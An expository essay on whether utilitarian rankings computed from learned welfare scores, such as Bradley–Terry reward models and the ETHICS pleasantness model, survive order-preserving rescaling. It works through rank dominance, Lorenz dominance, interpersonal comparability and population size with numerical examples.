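# Testing whether utilitarian verdicts survive order-preserving rescaling of learned welfare scores

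## Welfare scores, sums and what rescaling can change

Utilitarianism, in its simplest form, ranks actions by the total welfare of the people they affect. Applying it requires a number for how well off each person would be under each action, and a machine-learning model can supply those numbers. Developers usually train such a model on pairs of outcomes that people have compared. Each comparison records which outcome is better, but not by how much. Many different sets of numbers therefore agree with the same comparisons, and their totals can favor different actions. The rescaling test checks for this problem by replacing the model's numbers with others in the same order, adding them again, and seeing whether the ranking of the actions has changed.

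### The sum and the score

*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) sets out the utilitarian rule as economists formalize it. Utility is an index of how well a person's life goes as a whole. For a fixed population, x is better than y if and only if total utility is greater in x than in y, however it is divided among people.

A welfare score is the number a trained model gives to how good an outcome is for one person, and it is used in place of that person's utility. It seldom covers a whole life. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced the ETHICS dataset of moral judgments, describes a model that gives a short scenario a single number for its pleasantness. The paper links this task to maximizing the sum of everyone's utility. Once a model has scored each affected person under each action, the verdict is the ranking of the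 actions by the sums of their scores.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge prefers x to y with a probability equal to x's share of their combined strength. If the score u is the logarithm of the strength, the probability becomes

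P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

Two outcomes with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An outcome with a lead of 1 point has a 73 percent chance, a lead of 2 gives 88 percent and a lead of 4 gives 98 percent. During training, a program computes the probability, under the current scores, of the choice the person made in each pair. It then adjusts the model to reduce the average negative logarithm of these probabilities.

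The formula uses only differences between scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that the data fix the scores up to a constant only among items connected by a network of comparisons, which matters once several people are involved. If Ann compares only outcomes for herself, and Ben only outcomes for himself, the data do not determine how Ann's scores compare with Ben's.

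Bradley–Terry scores can, in principle, carry information about the size of differences between outcomes. If many people compare the same two outcomes, the share who choose each one determines the gap between the scores, and stretching the scale unevenly would make the model predict the wrong shares. But the gap also depends on which S-shaped curve the formula uses, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe an alternative based on the normal distribution. Suppose people choose the better outcome 73.1 percent of the time in one pair and 98.2 percent of the time in another. On the Bradley–Terry curve the gaps are 1 and 4. On the normal curve they are about 0.62 and 2.10, so the larger gap is 3.4 times the smaller one instead of 4 times.

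Real datasets rarely contain such shares. Sun and colleagues note that developers often have half as many comparisons as items, so that each item appears in only one comparison. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that one choice cannot show how often the same choice would recur. They also doubt that shares measure importance at all. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula assigns both improvements about the same gap.

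Whitfill and Slocum then asked labelers how much money the improvement from one chatbot response to another was worth, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on those amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage may come from training on the same kind of number the model had to predict. They also study one developer's trade-offs between prompts, not trade-offs between people. Still, in both settings, a record of who preferred what does not determine how much was at stake.

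### Rescaling before adding

An order-preserving rescaling, also called a monotone transformation, replaces every score u with f(u), where f is strictly increasing, so f(u) is greater than f(v) whenever u is greater than v. Logarithms, square roots and squares are all strictly increasing for positive scores. A rescaled model still puts the better outcome first in every pair where the original model did.

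For many purposes, the order of the scores is enough. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model, which scores chatbot responses, needs to match the true reward only up to a monotone transformation if its job is to find the best response. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) replaces each raw reward with the probability that a fresh response to the same prompt would score lower, because raw Bradley–Terry rewards are not comparable from one prompt to the next. This doesn't change which response to a given prompt ranks highest.

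The choice of f matters because utilitarian verdicts depend on sums of scores. Suppose action A gives Ann a score of 1 and Ben a score of 9, while action B gives them 4 and 5. A has the higher total, 10 to 9. If each score is replaced with its natural logarithm, A's total is ln 1 + ln 9 = ln 9, or about 2.20, and B's is ln 4 + ln 5 = ln 20, or about 3.00, so B now has the higher total. The scores 1, 4, 5 and 9 have become 0, 1.39, 1.61 and 2.20, which are in the same order. A flip is a change of verdict caused by an order-preserving rescaling.

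A verdict can survive one rescaling and flip under another. Choosing A over B lowers Ann's score by 3 points and raises Ben's by 4, so A has the higher total. In logarithms, Ann's loss is 1.39 and Ben's gain is only 0.59, because the logarithm compresses the top of the scale more than the bottom. Square roots compress the top less than logarithms do, but they still favor B, with a total of 4.24 against 4 for A. Squaring stretches the top of the scale and leaves A ahead by 82 to 41.

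Adding logarithms ranks actions in the same order as multiplying the original scores, so an action with a product of 20 ranks above one with a product of 9. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats the product of utilities as a separate rule, called Nash welfare. In its example, one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums tie, but the product is higher for the first response. Blackorby and colleagues use a broader term, Generalized Utilitarianism, for rules that add up transformed utilities. Some of these rules are inequality-averse.

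We can therefore describe what happened to Ann and Ben in two ways. The analyst may have written down the same facts about their welfare on a different scale, or may have kept the scale and adopted a different moral rule that gives more weight to a person who has little. The arithmetic is the same either way. The choice between the descriptions depends on whether one scale of welfare is correct, which economists and philosophers dispute.

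### Levels and gains

Ordinal information covers only which of two outcomes is better, while cardinal information also covers how differences in welfare compare in size. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate the contrast with surveys in which people rate their own health as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor. Researchers commonly code the answers as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Morreau and Weymark observe that 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would be equally valid, because only the order of the grades is meaningful.

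The choice of coding starts to matter when someone adds the scores. Suppose treatment plan A leaves one patient in excellent health and another in poor health, while plan B leaves one in very good health and the other in good health. Plan B has the higher total on the usual coding (7 to 6) but the lower total on the alternative coding (7 to 11).

Sums over several people also require interpersonal comparability, which means that one person's welfare level or gain can be compared with another's. Levels can be comparable when gains are not, and vice versa. It is meaningful to ask whether Ann is better off than Ben if levels are comparable, and whether Ben gains more than Ann loses if gains are.

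In the same example, adding 10 to both of Ann's scores gives 11 and 9 under A, and 14 and 5 under B. Each person's gain or loss from choosing B over A is unchanged, so A still has the higher total, 20 against 19. But a rule based only on the worst-off person's score now favors A instead of B, because the lowest scores have gone from 1 under A and 4 under B to 9 and 5. Taking logarithms of everyone's original scores reverses the ranking by sum but keeps the ranking by lowest score.

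Economists make this precise by listing the changes to the numbers that lose no meaningful information and requiring a ranking to stay the same under all of them. For a fixed group of people, the table below applies the definitions of Blackorby and colleagues and the case of comparable levels from Morreau and Weymark.

| Information in the scores | Changes that lose none of it | Ranking by lowest score | Ranking by sum |
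|---|---|---|---|
| Order within each person only | A separate increasing function for each person | Can change | Can change |
| Comparable levels | One increasing function for everyone | Fixed | Can change |
| Comparable gains | One positive multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each person | Can change | Fixed |
| Comparable levels and gains | One positive multiplier and one constant for everyone | Fixed | Fixed |

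The sum ranks two actions the same way after any rescaling that keeps gains comparable across people. Such a rescaling changes person i's score u to a_i + bu, where b is positive and the same for everyone. Each action's total becomes b times the old total plus the sum of the constants a_i. The same people appear under both actions, so the constants cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. The new difference is therefore b times the old one and has the same sign.

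Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, list the rules that satisfy a few standard conditions, including that everyone counts equally and that a unanimous preference prevails. If gains can be compared between people, the remaining rule is the sum. If only levels can be compared, the ranking must follow either the lowest score or the highest. If neither can be compared, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule satisfies the conditions. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines comparability as the existence of a common unit of utility, and finds that applying the same increasing function to everyone's utility generally destroys that comparability.

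Pairwise comparisons can partly meet these demands. If labelers judge whether Ann's outcome is better for Ann than Ben's outcome is for Ben, the data support comparisons of welfare levels. But the sum requires comparable gains, and such judgments alone do not provide them, however many a developer collects.

### The steps of the test

The rescaling test puts the point to work on a particular verdict.

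1. Score each affected person under each action, add the scores, and note which action wins.
2. Choose a strictly increasing function f and apply it to each person's score separately, with the same f for every person and every action.
3. Add the rescaled scores for each action.
4. Compare the new verdict with the old one. If the ranking of any two actions has changed, the verdict has flipped.

Using the same f for everyone assumes that the model's welfare levels are comparable between people. A stricter test would allow a different function for each person, but hardly any verdict could pass it, because whenever the winning action leaves even one person worse off than the alternative, the tester could stretch that person's scores until the loss outweighed everyone else's gains.

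In the second step, a tester can easily rescale the totals by mistake instead of the individual scores. The verdict then never flips, because f(10) is greater than f(9) for every strictly increasing f. The same is true of rescaling averages over a fixed group, so either test passes whatever the scores are.

No paper appears to have proposed this test for learned welfare scores, but its parts come from welfare economics and measurement theory. Morreau and Weymark trace the practice of expressing comparability through permitted transformations to work by Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts between 1970 and 1980, which drew on an older theory of measurement scales.

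Two machine learning papers report related tests. *What are the best systems?* (2022) examines how to rank language-processing systems across several tasks. It reports that doubling the scores on one task produced an error above 90 percent in rankings by mean score but did not change rankings built from ranks. Doubling one task's scores resembles stretching one person's welfare scores and leaving the others alone, whereas the rescaling test applies the same nonlinear transformation to everyone's scores. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, come closer in one respect, since they fit a Bradley–Terry utility to each person and then add the utilities. They also check what happens when utility is not linear in an option's attributes, but they do so by enriching the description that goes into the utility function,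 not by rescaling the utilities that come out.

The test is interesting partly because of the claim that a flip shows the verdict depends on an arbitrary scale. This follows only if f(u) is as good a measure of welfare as u. Someone with independent reasons to trust the original scale can reply that the logarithm is a wrong measure of Ann's and Ben's welfare.

The other claim is that if a verdict survives rescaling, ordinal information is enough to reach it. Trying one function can't support this claim, because the verdict for A survives squaring the scores but not taking their logarithms. The verdict has to survive every strictly increasing function, and a tester can check them all at once using a condition called rank dominance. The condition holds if, when each action's scores are sorted from worst to best, one action's score is at least as high as the other's at every position.

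## A worked case: two actions, three people and every possible rescaling

Suppose a model gives Ann, Ben and Carla welfare scores of 2, 4 and 9 under action A, and 1, 5 and 6 under action B. Compared with B, A gives Ann 1 point more, Ben 1 less and Carla 3 more, so A has the higher total, 15 to 12. A tester rescaling these scores would probably start with a few familiar functions.

| Rescaling | Total for A | Total for B | Higher total |
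|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12 | A |
| Natural logarithm | 4.28 | 3.40 | A |
| Square root | 6.41 | 5.69 | A |
| Square | 101 | 62 | A |
| Exponential | 8,165 | 555 | A |
| Sigmoid centered at 4.5 | 1.442 | 1.469 | B |

A wins with the logarithm, square root, square and exponential, and many testers would try only these. The last row uses a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve f(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − 4.5))). It is strictly increasing, so the six scores stay in order, but the other action wins.

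The sigmoid f(u) is the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge would prefer an outcome with score u to a reference outcome with score 4.5. For Ann, Ben and Carla, these probabilities are 8, 38 and 99 percent under A, and 3, 62 and 82 percent under B. An engineer who stored these probabilities instead of raw scores would get the opposite verdict from the same model.

The choice of reference outcome also matters. If the sigmoid is centered at 3 or 5 instead of 4.5, A keeps the higher total, so a tester could include a sigmoid and still miss the flip.

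### Adding by steps instead of by people

We can see why the verdict flips by splitting each rescaled score into steps. The scores that occur under either action are 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. A person with a score of 4 contributes f(1), plus the rise from f(1) to f(2), plus the rise from f(2) to f(4). Everyone starts from f(1), and each later rise counts toward an action's total once for every person who reaches that score. The totals therefore depend on how many people reach each score.

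| Threshold | People at or above it under A | People at or above it under B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Multiplying each difference by the rise that leads up to its threshold gives A's lead over B for any function f:

[f(2) − f(1)] − [f(5) − f(4)] + [f(9) − f(6)].

Without rescaling, this is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. B wins only if the rise from 4 to 5 exceeds the other two rises combined after rescaling. A concave function, such as the logarithm, cannot produce this result because it never gets steeper as scores increase, so the rise from 1 to 2 is at least as large as the rise from 4 to 5. A convex function, such as the exponential, cannot produce it either because it never gets flatter, so the rise from 6 to 9 is at least as large as the rise from 4 to 5.

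A therefore wins under every increasing concave function and every increasing convex one, so infinitely many trials would succeed. The sigmoid is neither concave nor convex over this range. It is steepest at 4.5, so its rise from 4 to 5 is 0.245, which is more than the other two rises combined (0.047 + 0.171 = 0.218).

### The complete test

We can use the same count to test all functions at once. For two actions A and B that affect the same number of people, A wins or ties under every strictly increasing function if and only if A rank-dominates B, provided the same function is applied to everyone's scores.

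The theorem comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty. *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (Quirk and Saposnik, 1962) proved it for gambles, and *Rank-dominance in income distributions* (Saposnik, 1981) extended it to societies, where the sorted numbers are incomes and f is a utility function that everybody shares. In the rescaling test, welfare scores replace incomes.

To prove the theorem, list all the different scores that occur under either action in increasing order, t_0 < t_1 < … < t_m. Let N_A(t) be the number of people who score at least t under A, and let N_B(t) be the number under B. Adding by steps, as before, gives

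Σ f(a_i) − Σ f(b_i) = Σ_k [f(t_k) − f(t_(k−1))] × [N_A(t_k) − N_B(t_k)],

where k runs from 1 to m. The first bracket is always positive, because f is strictly increasing. If A has at least as many people as B at every threshold, no term in the sum is negative, so A wins or ties whatever f is.

Suppose A has fewer people than B at or above some threshold. Because the rises can be any positive numbers, the tester can make the rise at that threshold large enough to outweigh all the others. In the example, replacing the scores 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 with 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 puts B ahead. A's total becomes 1 + 2 + 7 = 10, and B's becomes 0 + 5 + 6 = 11. Straight lines between these points complete the function.

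The last step of the proof connects the counts with the sorted scores. At least j people score t or more exactly when the j-th highest score is at least t. So if A's score is at least as high as B's at every position, A also has at least as many people at every threshold. If A's j-th highest score is lower than B's, then with B's j-th highest score as the threshold, at least j people reach it under B but fewer than j do under A.

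If A rank-dominates B and is strictly higher at one or more positions, then under every strictly increasing f some term in the sum is positive and none is negative, so A has a strictly higher total. Mosler and Scarsini set out the general principle behind this argument, which is that an inequality that holds for each step function in a class also holds for any sum of positive multiples of those steps and for any limit of such sums. The method therefore extends to very large populations, where an analyst works with proportions instead of head counts.

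In practice, the tester does not need to choose any functions:

1. Sort the scores under each action from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the two lists position by position.
3. If the winning action's score is at least as high at every position, its verdict survives every common rescaling.
4. If its score is lower at some position, a steep enough sigmoid centered between the two scores at that position will produce a flip.

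In the example, A's scores of 2 and 9 are higher than B's 1 and 6, but A's 4 is lower than B's 5. The fourth step therefore gives a sigmoid centered at 4.5. Making the curve five times as steep widens B's lead, with totals of 1.92 for B and 1.08 for A. As the curve gets steeper still, the totals approach 2 and 1, the numbers of people who score above 4.5 under B and A respectively.

The verdict for A would survive every rescaling only if the scores in the middle position changed. If Ben scored 5 under A instead of 4, A would rank-dominate B. Raising Carla's score from 9 to 900 would add 891 points to A's total, but rescaling could still reverse the verdict because f can be almost flat above 6.

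With more people, there are more positions at which the winner can fall behind. If all the scores are different and every order of them is equally likely, the chance that either action rank-dominates the other is 2/(n + 1) for n people. That is 50 percent for three people, 18 percent for ten and 2 percent for a hundred. The scores of real actions are usually less random. A policy that helps many people slightly and barely affects the rest can pass even with millions of people. The test also gives only a yes or a no, whereas researchers who study happiness surveys have measured how much rescaling a reversal takes.

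### What else agrees with a surviving verdict

A verdict that passes the complete test does not depend on adding the scores, as utilitarianism does. Saposnik's 1981 paper proves that rank dominance is equivalent to agreement among all rules that treat people alike and never count a higher individual score as a loss. These rules include the sum, the product of positive scores and the lowest score. Rank dominance guarantees their agreement because each rule gives the same answer when the scores are sorted, and the dominant action's sorted scores are at least as high at every position. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, call a ranking a "unanimity" partial ordering if it includes only the comparisons on which every admissible rule agrees.

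If a rule ranks actions by the score at one fixed position in the sorted list, a common rescaling never changes its verdict. Social choice theorists call such a rule a positional dictatorship. Here, A wins 2 to 1 on the lowest score and 9 to 6 on the highest, while B wins 5 to 4 on the median. In *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, Manski and Mullahy (2025) propose rules of this type for judging medical treatments because ranking by a fixed quantile, unlike ranking by the mean, needs only ordinal utility. They point out that researchers already do something similar when they compare median survival times in clinical trials.

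The median's verdict, however, can depend on the score of someone the choice does not affect. Suppose A gives two people 2 and 9, B gives them 5 and 6, and a third person has the same score either way. If the third person's score is 0, B has the higher median, 5 to 2. If it is 10, A does, 9 to 6. The sum avoids this because the third person's score cancels, but an order-preserving rescaling can reverse the sum's verdict.

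### Allowing only concave functions

A tester may have reasons to rule out functions that stretch the top of the scale and allow only concave ones. Under a concave f, an extra point counts for at least as much when it goes to a person with a low score as to a person with a high one. A verdict that survives every increasing concave function holds for every degree of inequality aversion that this family of rules can express, including none.

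The complete test for this smaller class uses running totals. An action's running totals are its lowest score, the sum of its two lowest scores and the sum of all three. A's are 2, 6 and 15, and B's are 1, 6 and 12. A's totals are never lower than B's, so A has generalized Lorenz dominance over B. The name comes from the Lorenz curve, which shows the share of all income that goes to the poorest part of a population. The generalized version uses amounts instead of shares, so it can also compare distributions with different totals.

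*Stochastic Orders in Welfare Economics* (Le Breton, 1991) presents the theorem that one distribution generalized Lorenz dominates another if and only if its total is at least as high under every increasing concave function. Economists often cite work from 1983 and 1984 by Anthony Shorrocks and Nanak Kakwani for this result, but *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism* (Trannoy and Weymark, 2007) traces the fixed-population version to a 1949 paper by Tomić in Serbo-Croatian.

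A proof can again rearrange the sum. Sort both lists, and let d_k be A's score minus B's at position k. Let D_k be A's lead in the running total up to that position, and let c_k be the average slope of f between the two scores there. (If the scores are equal, use the slope of f at that point.) Then A's lead after rescaling is

c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + … + c_n d_n = (c_1 − c_2)D_1 + (c_2 − c_3)D_2 + … + c_n D_n.

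Because f is concave, its slopes do not increase from one position to the next, so none of the brackets is negative. The last slope, c_n, is not negative because f is increasing. If no running lead D_k is negative either, A's rescaled total cannot be lower than the other action's. In the example, the running leads are 1, 0 and 3. Ann's 1-point gain is at a lower score than Ben's 1-point loss, so a concave function gives her gain at least as much weight as his loss.

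For the converse, suppose A's running total is behind at position k. Capping every score at B's k-th lowest score then puts A behind overall, because each person after position k adds exactly the cap under B and at most the cap under A. The cap is concave but not strictly increasing. Replacing the flat part with a small enough positive slope makes it strictly increasing without changing the winner.

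This test explains the flip in the earlier two-person example, where A gave Ann 1 and Ben 9, and B gave Ann 4 and Ben 5. The running totals are 1 and 10 for A, and 4 and 9 for B. Neither action is ahead on both totals, so some concave function had to rank B higher, as the logarithm did.

For increasing convex functions, the running totals start from the highest score. They are 9, 13 and 15 for A and 6, 11 and 12 for B, so A passes this test too. The concave and convex tests together still don't cover the sigmoid, which is convex below its center and concave above it.

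### Surviving verdicts still need comparable levels

A verdict backed by rank dominance needs ordinal comparisons between people as well as within each person's scores, because sorting puts different people's scores in one list. In a two-person case from Saposnik's 1981 paper, action C gives Ann 5 and Ben 3, while action D gives Ann 2 and Ben 4. The sorted scores are 3 and 5 under C, and 2 and 4 under D, so C wins under every common rescaling, even though Ben is worse off under C. The comparison works only because Ben's 3 under C is higher than Ann's 2 under D, and Ann's 5 under C is higher than Ben's 4 under D.

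These are comparisons of welfare levels between people. If they have no meaning, the tester can multiply Ben's scores by 10 and leave Ann's alone. C's total is then 5 + 30 = 35, and D's is 2 + 40 = 42. Each person's own scores keep their order, but the verdict flips.

The Suppes–Sen grading principle, named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen, expresses rank dominance without sorted lists. One action ranks at least as high as another if each person under the first can be paired with a different person under the second who is no better off. If the first action rank-dominates the second, matching people by rank gives such a pairing. Conversely, if such a pairing exists, the first action has at least as many people at or above every welfare threshold, so it rank-dominates the second. *On evaluating income distributions* (Saposnik, 1983) establishes the equivalence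 for attainable income distributions.

If each person's scores can be rescaled with a different increasing function, a verdict is therefore sure to survive only when the winning action is at least as good for everyone. Economists call this condition Pareto dominance. It implies rank dominance, but C and D show that the reverse does not hold.

The extra requirement is hard to meet. If each person is equally likely to prefer either action, independently of the others, the chance that they all prefer the same one is 25 percent with three people and about 0.2 percent with ten. Comparable levels allow the common-function test to pass some verdicts on which people's interests conflict.

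Saposnik (1988), in *The distribution of income, incomplete information and the rank and Pareto criteria*, suggests that rank dominance can avoid interpersonal comparisons. If people maximize expected utility and do not know which position in the income distribution they will occupy, each can favor the dominant distribution on the basis of their own utility alone. This works for incomes because dollars provide a common scale without any comparison of welfare. A welfare model's scores have no such neutral unit, so ranking Ann's score below Ben's already compares their welfare.

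An opposite objection is that comparable welfare levels carry more information than the common-function test assumes. *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* argues that, under very general conditions, a general ability to compare people's welfare levels also makes it possible to compare differences in their welfare. If so, many of the test's rescalings would discard meaningful information, and a flip would be less worrying. But a finite set of labels gives a developer much less than a general ability to compare levels. Labels that put the six scores in the order 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 also fit 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, and the two sets of scores give different actions the higher total.

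### Uncertain outcomes

If an action can lead to several outcomes, the tester has to decide when to apply f. One option is to rescale the score in each possible outcome, then average over outcomes and add over people. The proof for actions with only one possible outcome still works if N_A(t) is redefined as the expected number of people who score at least t. The verdict for A survives every common rescaling if and only if this expected number is at least as high under A as under B at every threshold.

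The other option is to compute each person's expected score first and then rescale it. Without rescaling, averaging over outcomes and then summing over people gives the same total as summing first. With rescaling, the verdict can depend on whether the tester rescales before or after averaging. Suppose a coin toss gives 10 to either Ann or Ben and 0 to the other, while a safe action gives each of them 4. The coin toss gives each an expected score of 5, so it rank-dominates the safe action and wins under every rescaling of expected scores. But if the tester takes square roots of the scores in each outcome before averaging, the safe action wins, with a total of 4 against an expected total of 3.16 for the coin toss.

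Economists call the first option ex post and the second ex ante. Blackorby and colleagues explain that an ex ante approach starts from the value each person assigns to an uncertain prospect, while an ex post approach ranks the results once the uncertainty is over and then combines those judgments. Testers who report that a verdict passed should also report which approach they used, since the coin toss passes under one and fails under the other.

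Choices under uncertainty can also narrow the range of permitted functions. Suppose Ann is indifferent between a certain outcome with a score of 5 and an even chance of outcomes with scores of 1 and 9. The raw scores fit her indifference because the average of 1 and 9 is 5. If we replace the scores with their natural logarithms, the certain outcome scores 1.61 and the gamble averages only 1.10, so the rescaled model would wrongly predict that Ann prefers the certain outcome.

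Whitfill and Slocum prove a general result of this kind for chatbot policies, which assign a probability to each possible response. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant that may differ between prompts. The main step is to show that the rescaling function f must turn every weighted average of two values into the same weighted average of their rescaled values, which a strictly increasing function can do only if it is a straight line.

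Choices among gambles can therefore rule out the sigmoid, if we accept that people's choices follow expected scores. They do not settle the trade-off between Ann and Ben, because multiplying all of Ben's scores by 10 changes none of his choices among gambles but can change which action has the higher total. There is also a dispute about whether a scale derived from gambles measures welfare at all.

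### More than two actions

With more than two actions, the top choice survives every common rescaling if and only if it rank-dominates each of the others. The entire ranking survives only if every action rank-dominates the next one down. Often neither condition holds, and the order of some pairs depends on the rescaling.

The tester can then remove any action that another action strictly rank-dominates, since it can never come first. Some machine learning systems use the concave version of this idea to look for fair options. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) counts a recommender system's ranking as fair if, considering users and items together, no alternative dominates it in the generalized Lorenz sense. Choosing a concave welfare function then selects one of the remaining trade-offs. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using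 Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) applies Lorenz dominance to reinforcement learning with several objectives.

Removing dominated actions can still leave some that never win. Consider five people and three actions:

- X gives everyone a score of 1.
- Y gives three people 0 and two people 2.
- Z gives two people 0, two people 1 and one person 2.

Neither X nor Y rank-dominates Z, because Z has a higher top score than X and a higher middle score than Y. Yet no rescaling puts Z first. Subtracting a constant from f does not affect the comparison, so we can set f(0) = 0. The totals are then 5f(1) for X, 2f(2) for Y and 2f(1) + f(2) for Z. Z beats X only if f(2) is more than three times f(1), and it beats Y only if f(2) is less than twice f(1).

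Pairwise checks can therefore show whether a winner stays first under every rescaling, but not which actions could replace it. To find those, the tester can treat the gaps between neighboring scores as unknown positive numbers and use linear programming to search for gaps that put a given action first. The totals are weighted sums of these gaps, so the program will either find a suitable rescaling or show that none exists.

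### Different numbers of people

So far, both actions have affected the same number of people, so adding a constant to every score could not change the verdict. It can if the actions lead to populations of different sizes. Suppose one action results in two people with scores of 3 each, and the other in three people with scores of 2.5 each. The second has the higher total, 7.5 to 6. If we subtract 2 from every score, the first has the higher total, 2 to 1.5.

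Subtracting 2 points from every person's score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. But it removes 4 points from the smaller group's total and 6 from the larger group's, because the larger group has one more person. Subtracting 1.5 points per person makes the totals equal, and subtracting any more favors the smaller group. A model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula has an arbitrary zero point, so its raw totals cannot settle a choice between groups of different sizes, however accurately it predicts comparisons.

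The scores lack what population ethicists call a critical level, the score at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Blackorby and colleagues describe a rule that subtracts the critical level from everyone's utility before adding. Ordinary total utilitarianism is the special case in which the critical level is zero, and zero stands for a life that is neutral for the person who lives it. Subtracting 2 from every score while keeping the critical level at zero has the same effect as raising the critical level to 2. If the critical level moves down by 2 along with the scores, the verdict stays the same. Researchers have tried to locate a zero point for utilities fitted to language models.

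Once the critical level is known, the dominance tests apply again. Trannoy and Weymark add imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller group until the groups are the same size. The rule is indifferent to these additions, so they cannot affect the verdict. Trannoy and Weymark use the method for generalized Lorenz dominance, but it also works for rank dominance, as long as f is applied to the critical level too.

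With a critical level of 2, the comparison is between (2, 3, 3) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5), and neither group rank-dominates the other. With a critical level of 2.5, the smaller group becomes (2.5, 3, 3) and rank-dominates the larger one. If the tester knows only a range for the critical level, checking both ends is enough. Trannoy and Weymark prove this for concave functions, but their argument requires only that the function be increasing.

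Averages can also compare groups of different sizes. The averages here are 3 and 2.5, and subtracting the same number from every score leaves the smaller group ahead. To test other rescalings, we can copy each group until both have six members. The first group then has six people at 3 and the second has six at 2.5, so the first rank-dominates the second. Le Breton credits the economist Hugh Dalton with the principle that copying a whole population should not change its rank. But averaging replaces the sum with a different moral rule. Trannoy and Weymark note that it ranks a single person above a population of any size whose members all have the same, trivially lower utility.

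Fixing the zero point does not remove the original problem either. Blackorby and colleagues show that if each person's utility scale can only be multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, setting a neutral life at 0 and an excellent life at 1 makes the numbers fully comparable. The result depends on that restriction. Squaring also keeps 0 and 1 fixed, but it turns 0.5 into 0.25.

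## The ETHICS pleasantness model: a score trained to put scenarios in order

So far, we have used invented welfare scores for Ann, Ben and Carla. We can get real ones from the utilitarianism task of the ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and six colleagues released in 2020. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* prints some of the pleasantness scores that a trained model gave to short scenarios, so we can add them, rescale them and check whether the verdicts stay the same.

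### The pairs and the accuracy

Crowdworkers wrote small sets of scenarios and ranked each set from most to least pleasant, from the viewpoint of a typical person in the United States. In one pair, someone eats either an apple or a laundry detergent capsule that looks sweet but tastes sour. In another, someone learns on their birthday or on their wedding day that they have cancer. Seven other workers then ranked neighboring scenarios again, and the developers kept a set only if a majority agreed with all of its comparisons, which left about 23,000 pairs.

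The model scores each scenario separately. A pair counts as correct if the more pleasant scenario has the higher score, so guessing gets 50 percent right. The developers used an ordinary test set and a hard one of pairs that were especially difficult for two small models.

| Model | Ordinary test (%) | Hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3, rating scenarios from 1 to 10 | 73.7 | 64.8 |
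| BERT-large | 74.6 | 49.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9 | 67.4 |

GPT-3 was not trained on the pairs. Given a few sample ratings, it rated each new scenario from 1 to 10, whereas BERT-large learned scores with no upper or lower limit. Their accuracies on the ordinary test differ by less than one percentage point.

Later models do better. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, report that GPT-4 scored 88 percent on 100 hard pairs. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) built a Japanese counterpart, *JETHICS*, on which GPT-4o scored 93.4 percent and the smaller GPT-4o-mini only 59.7 percent. Much of this progress probably reflects general ability, since *Safetywashing* (2024) found an 82 percent correlation between chat models' accuracy on ETHICS as a whole and their general capabilities. Researchers still use the dataset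 as a routine check. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for example, used it to test whether altering a model's internal activity had damaged its other abilities.

GPT-4's 88 percent is not quite comparable with the older figures, because Rodionov and his coauthors showed the model both scenarios and asked which one a normal American would prefer, without asking for a utility value. This is a reasonable way to test moral knowledge, but it produces no utility values for a utilitarian to sum.

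### Affine and increasing transformations

The developers collected rankings instead of numbers for two reasons. Workers would have had trouble separating similarly good scenarios on a coarse numerical scale, and utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, for which the developers cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory. The book derives utilities from choices among gambles. As with Ann's choices, a utility function u derived this way can be replaced only with au + b, where a is positive.

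This makes the zero point and the unit arbitrary. It does not make everything else arbitrary, because the ratio

[u(x) − u(y)] / [u(y) − u(z)]

is the same on every permitted scale. The constant b cancels in each difference, and a cancels in the division. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. Neither has a natural zero, but on both of them the step from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20. Few people would conclude that a thermometer should report only which of two days was warmer.

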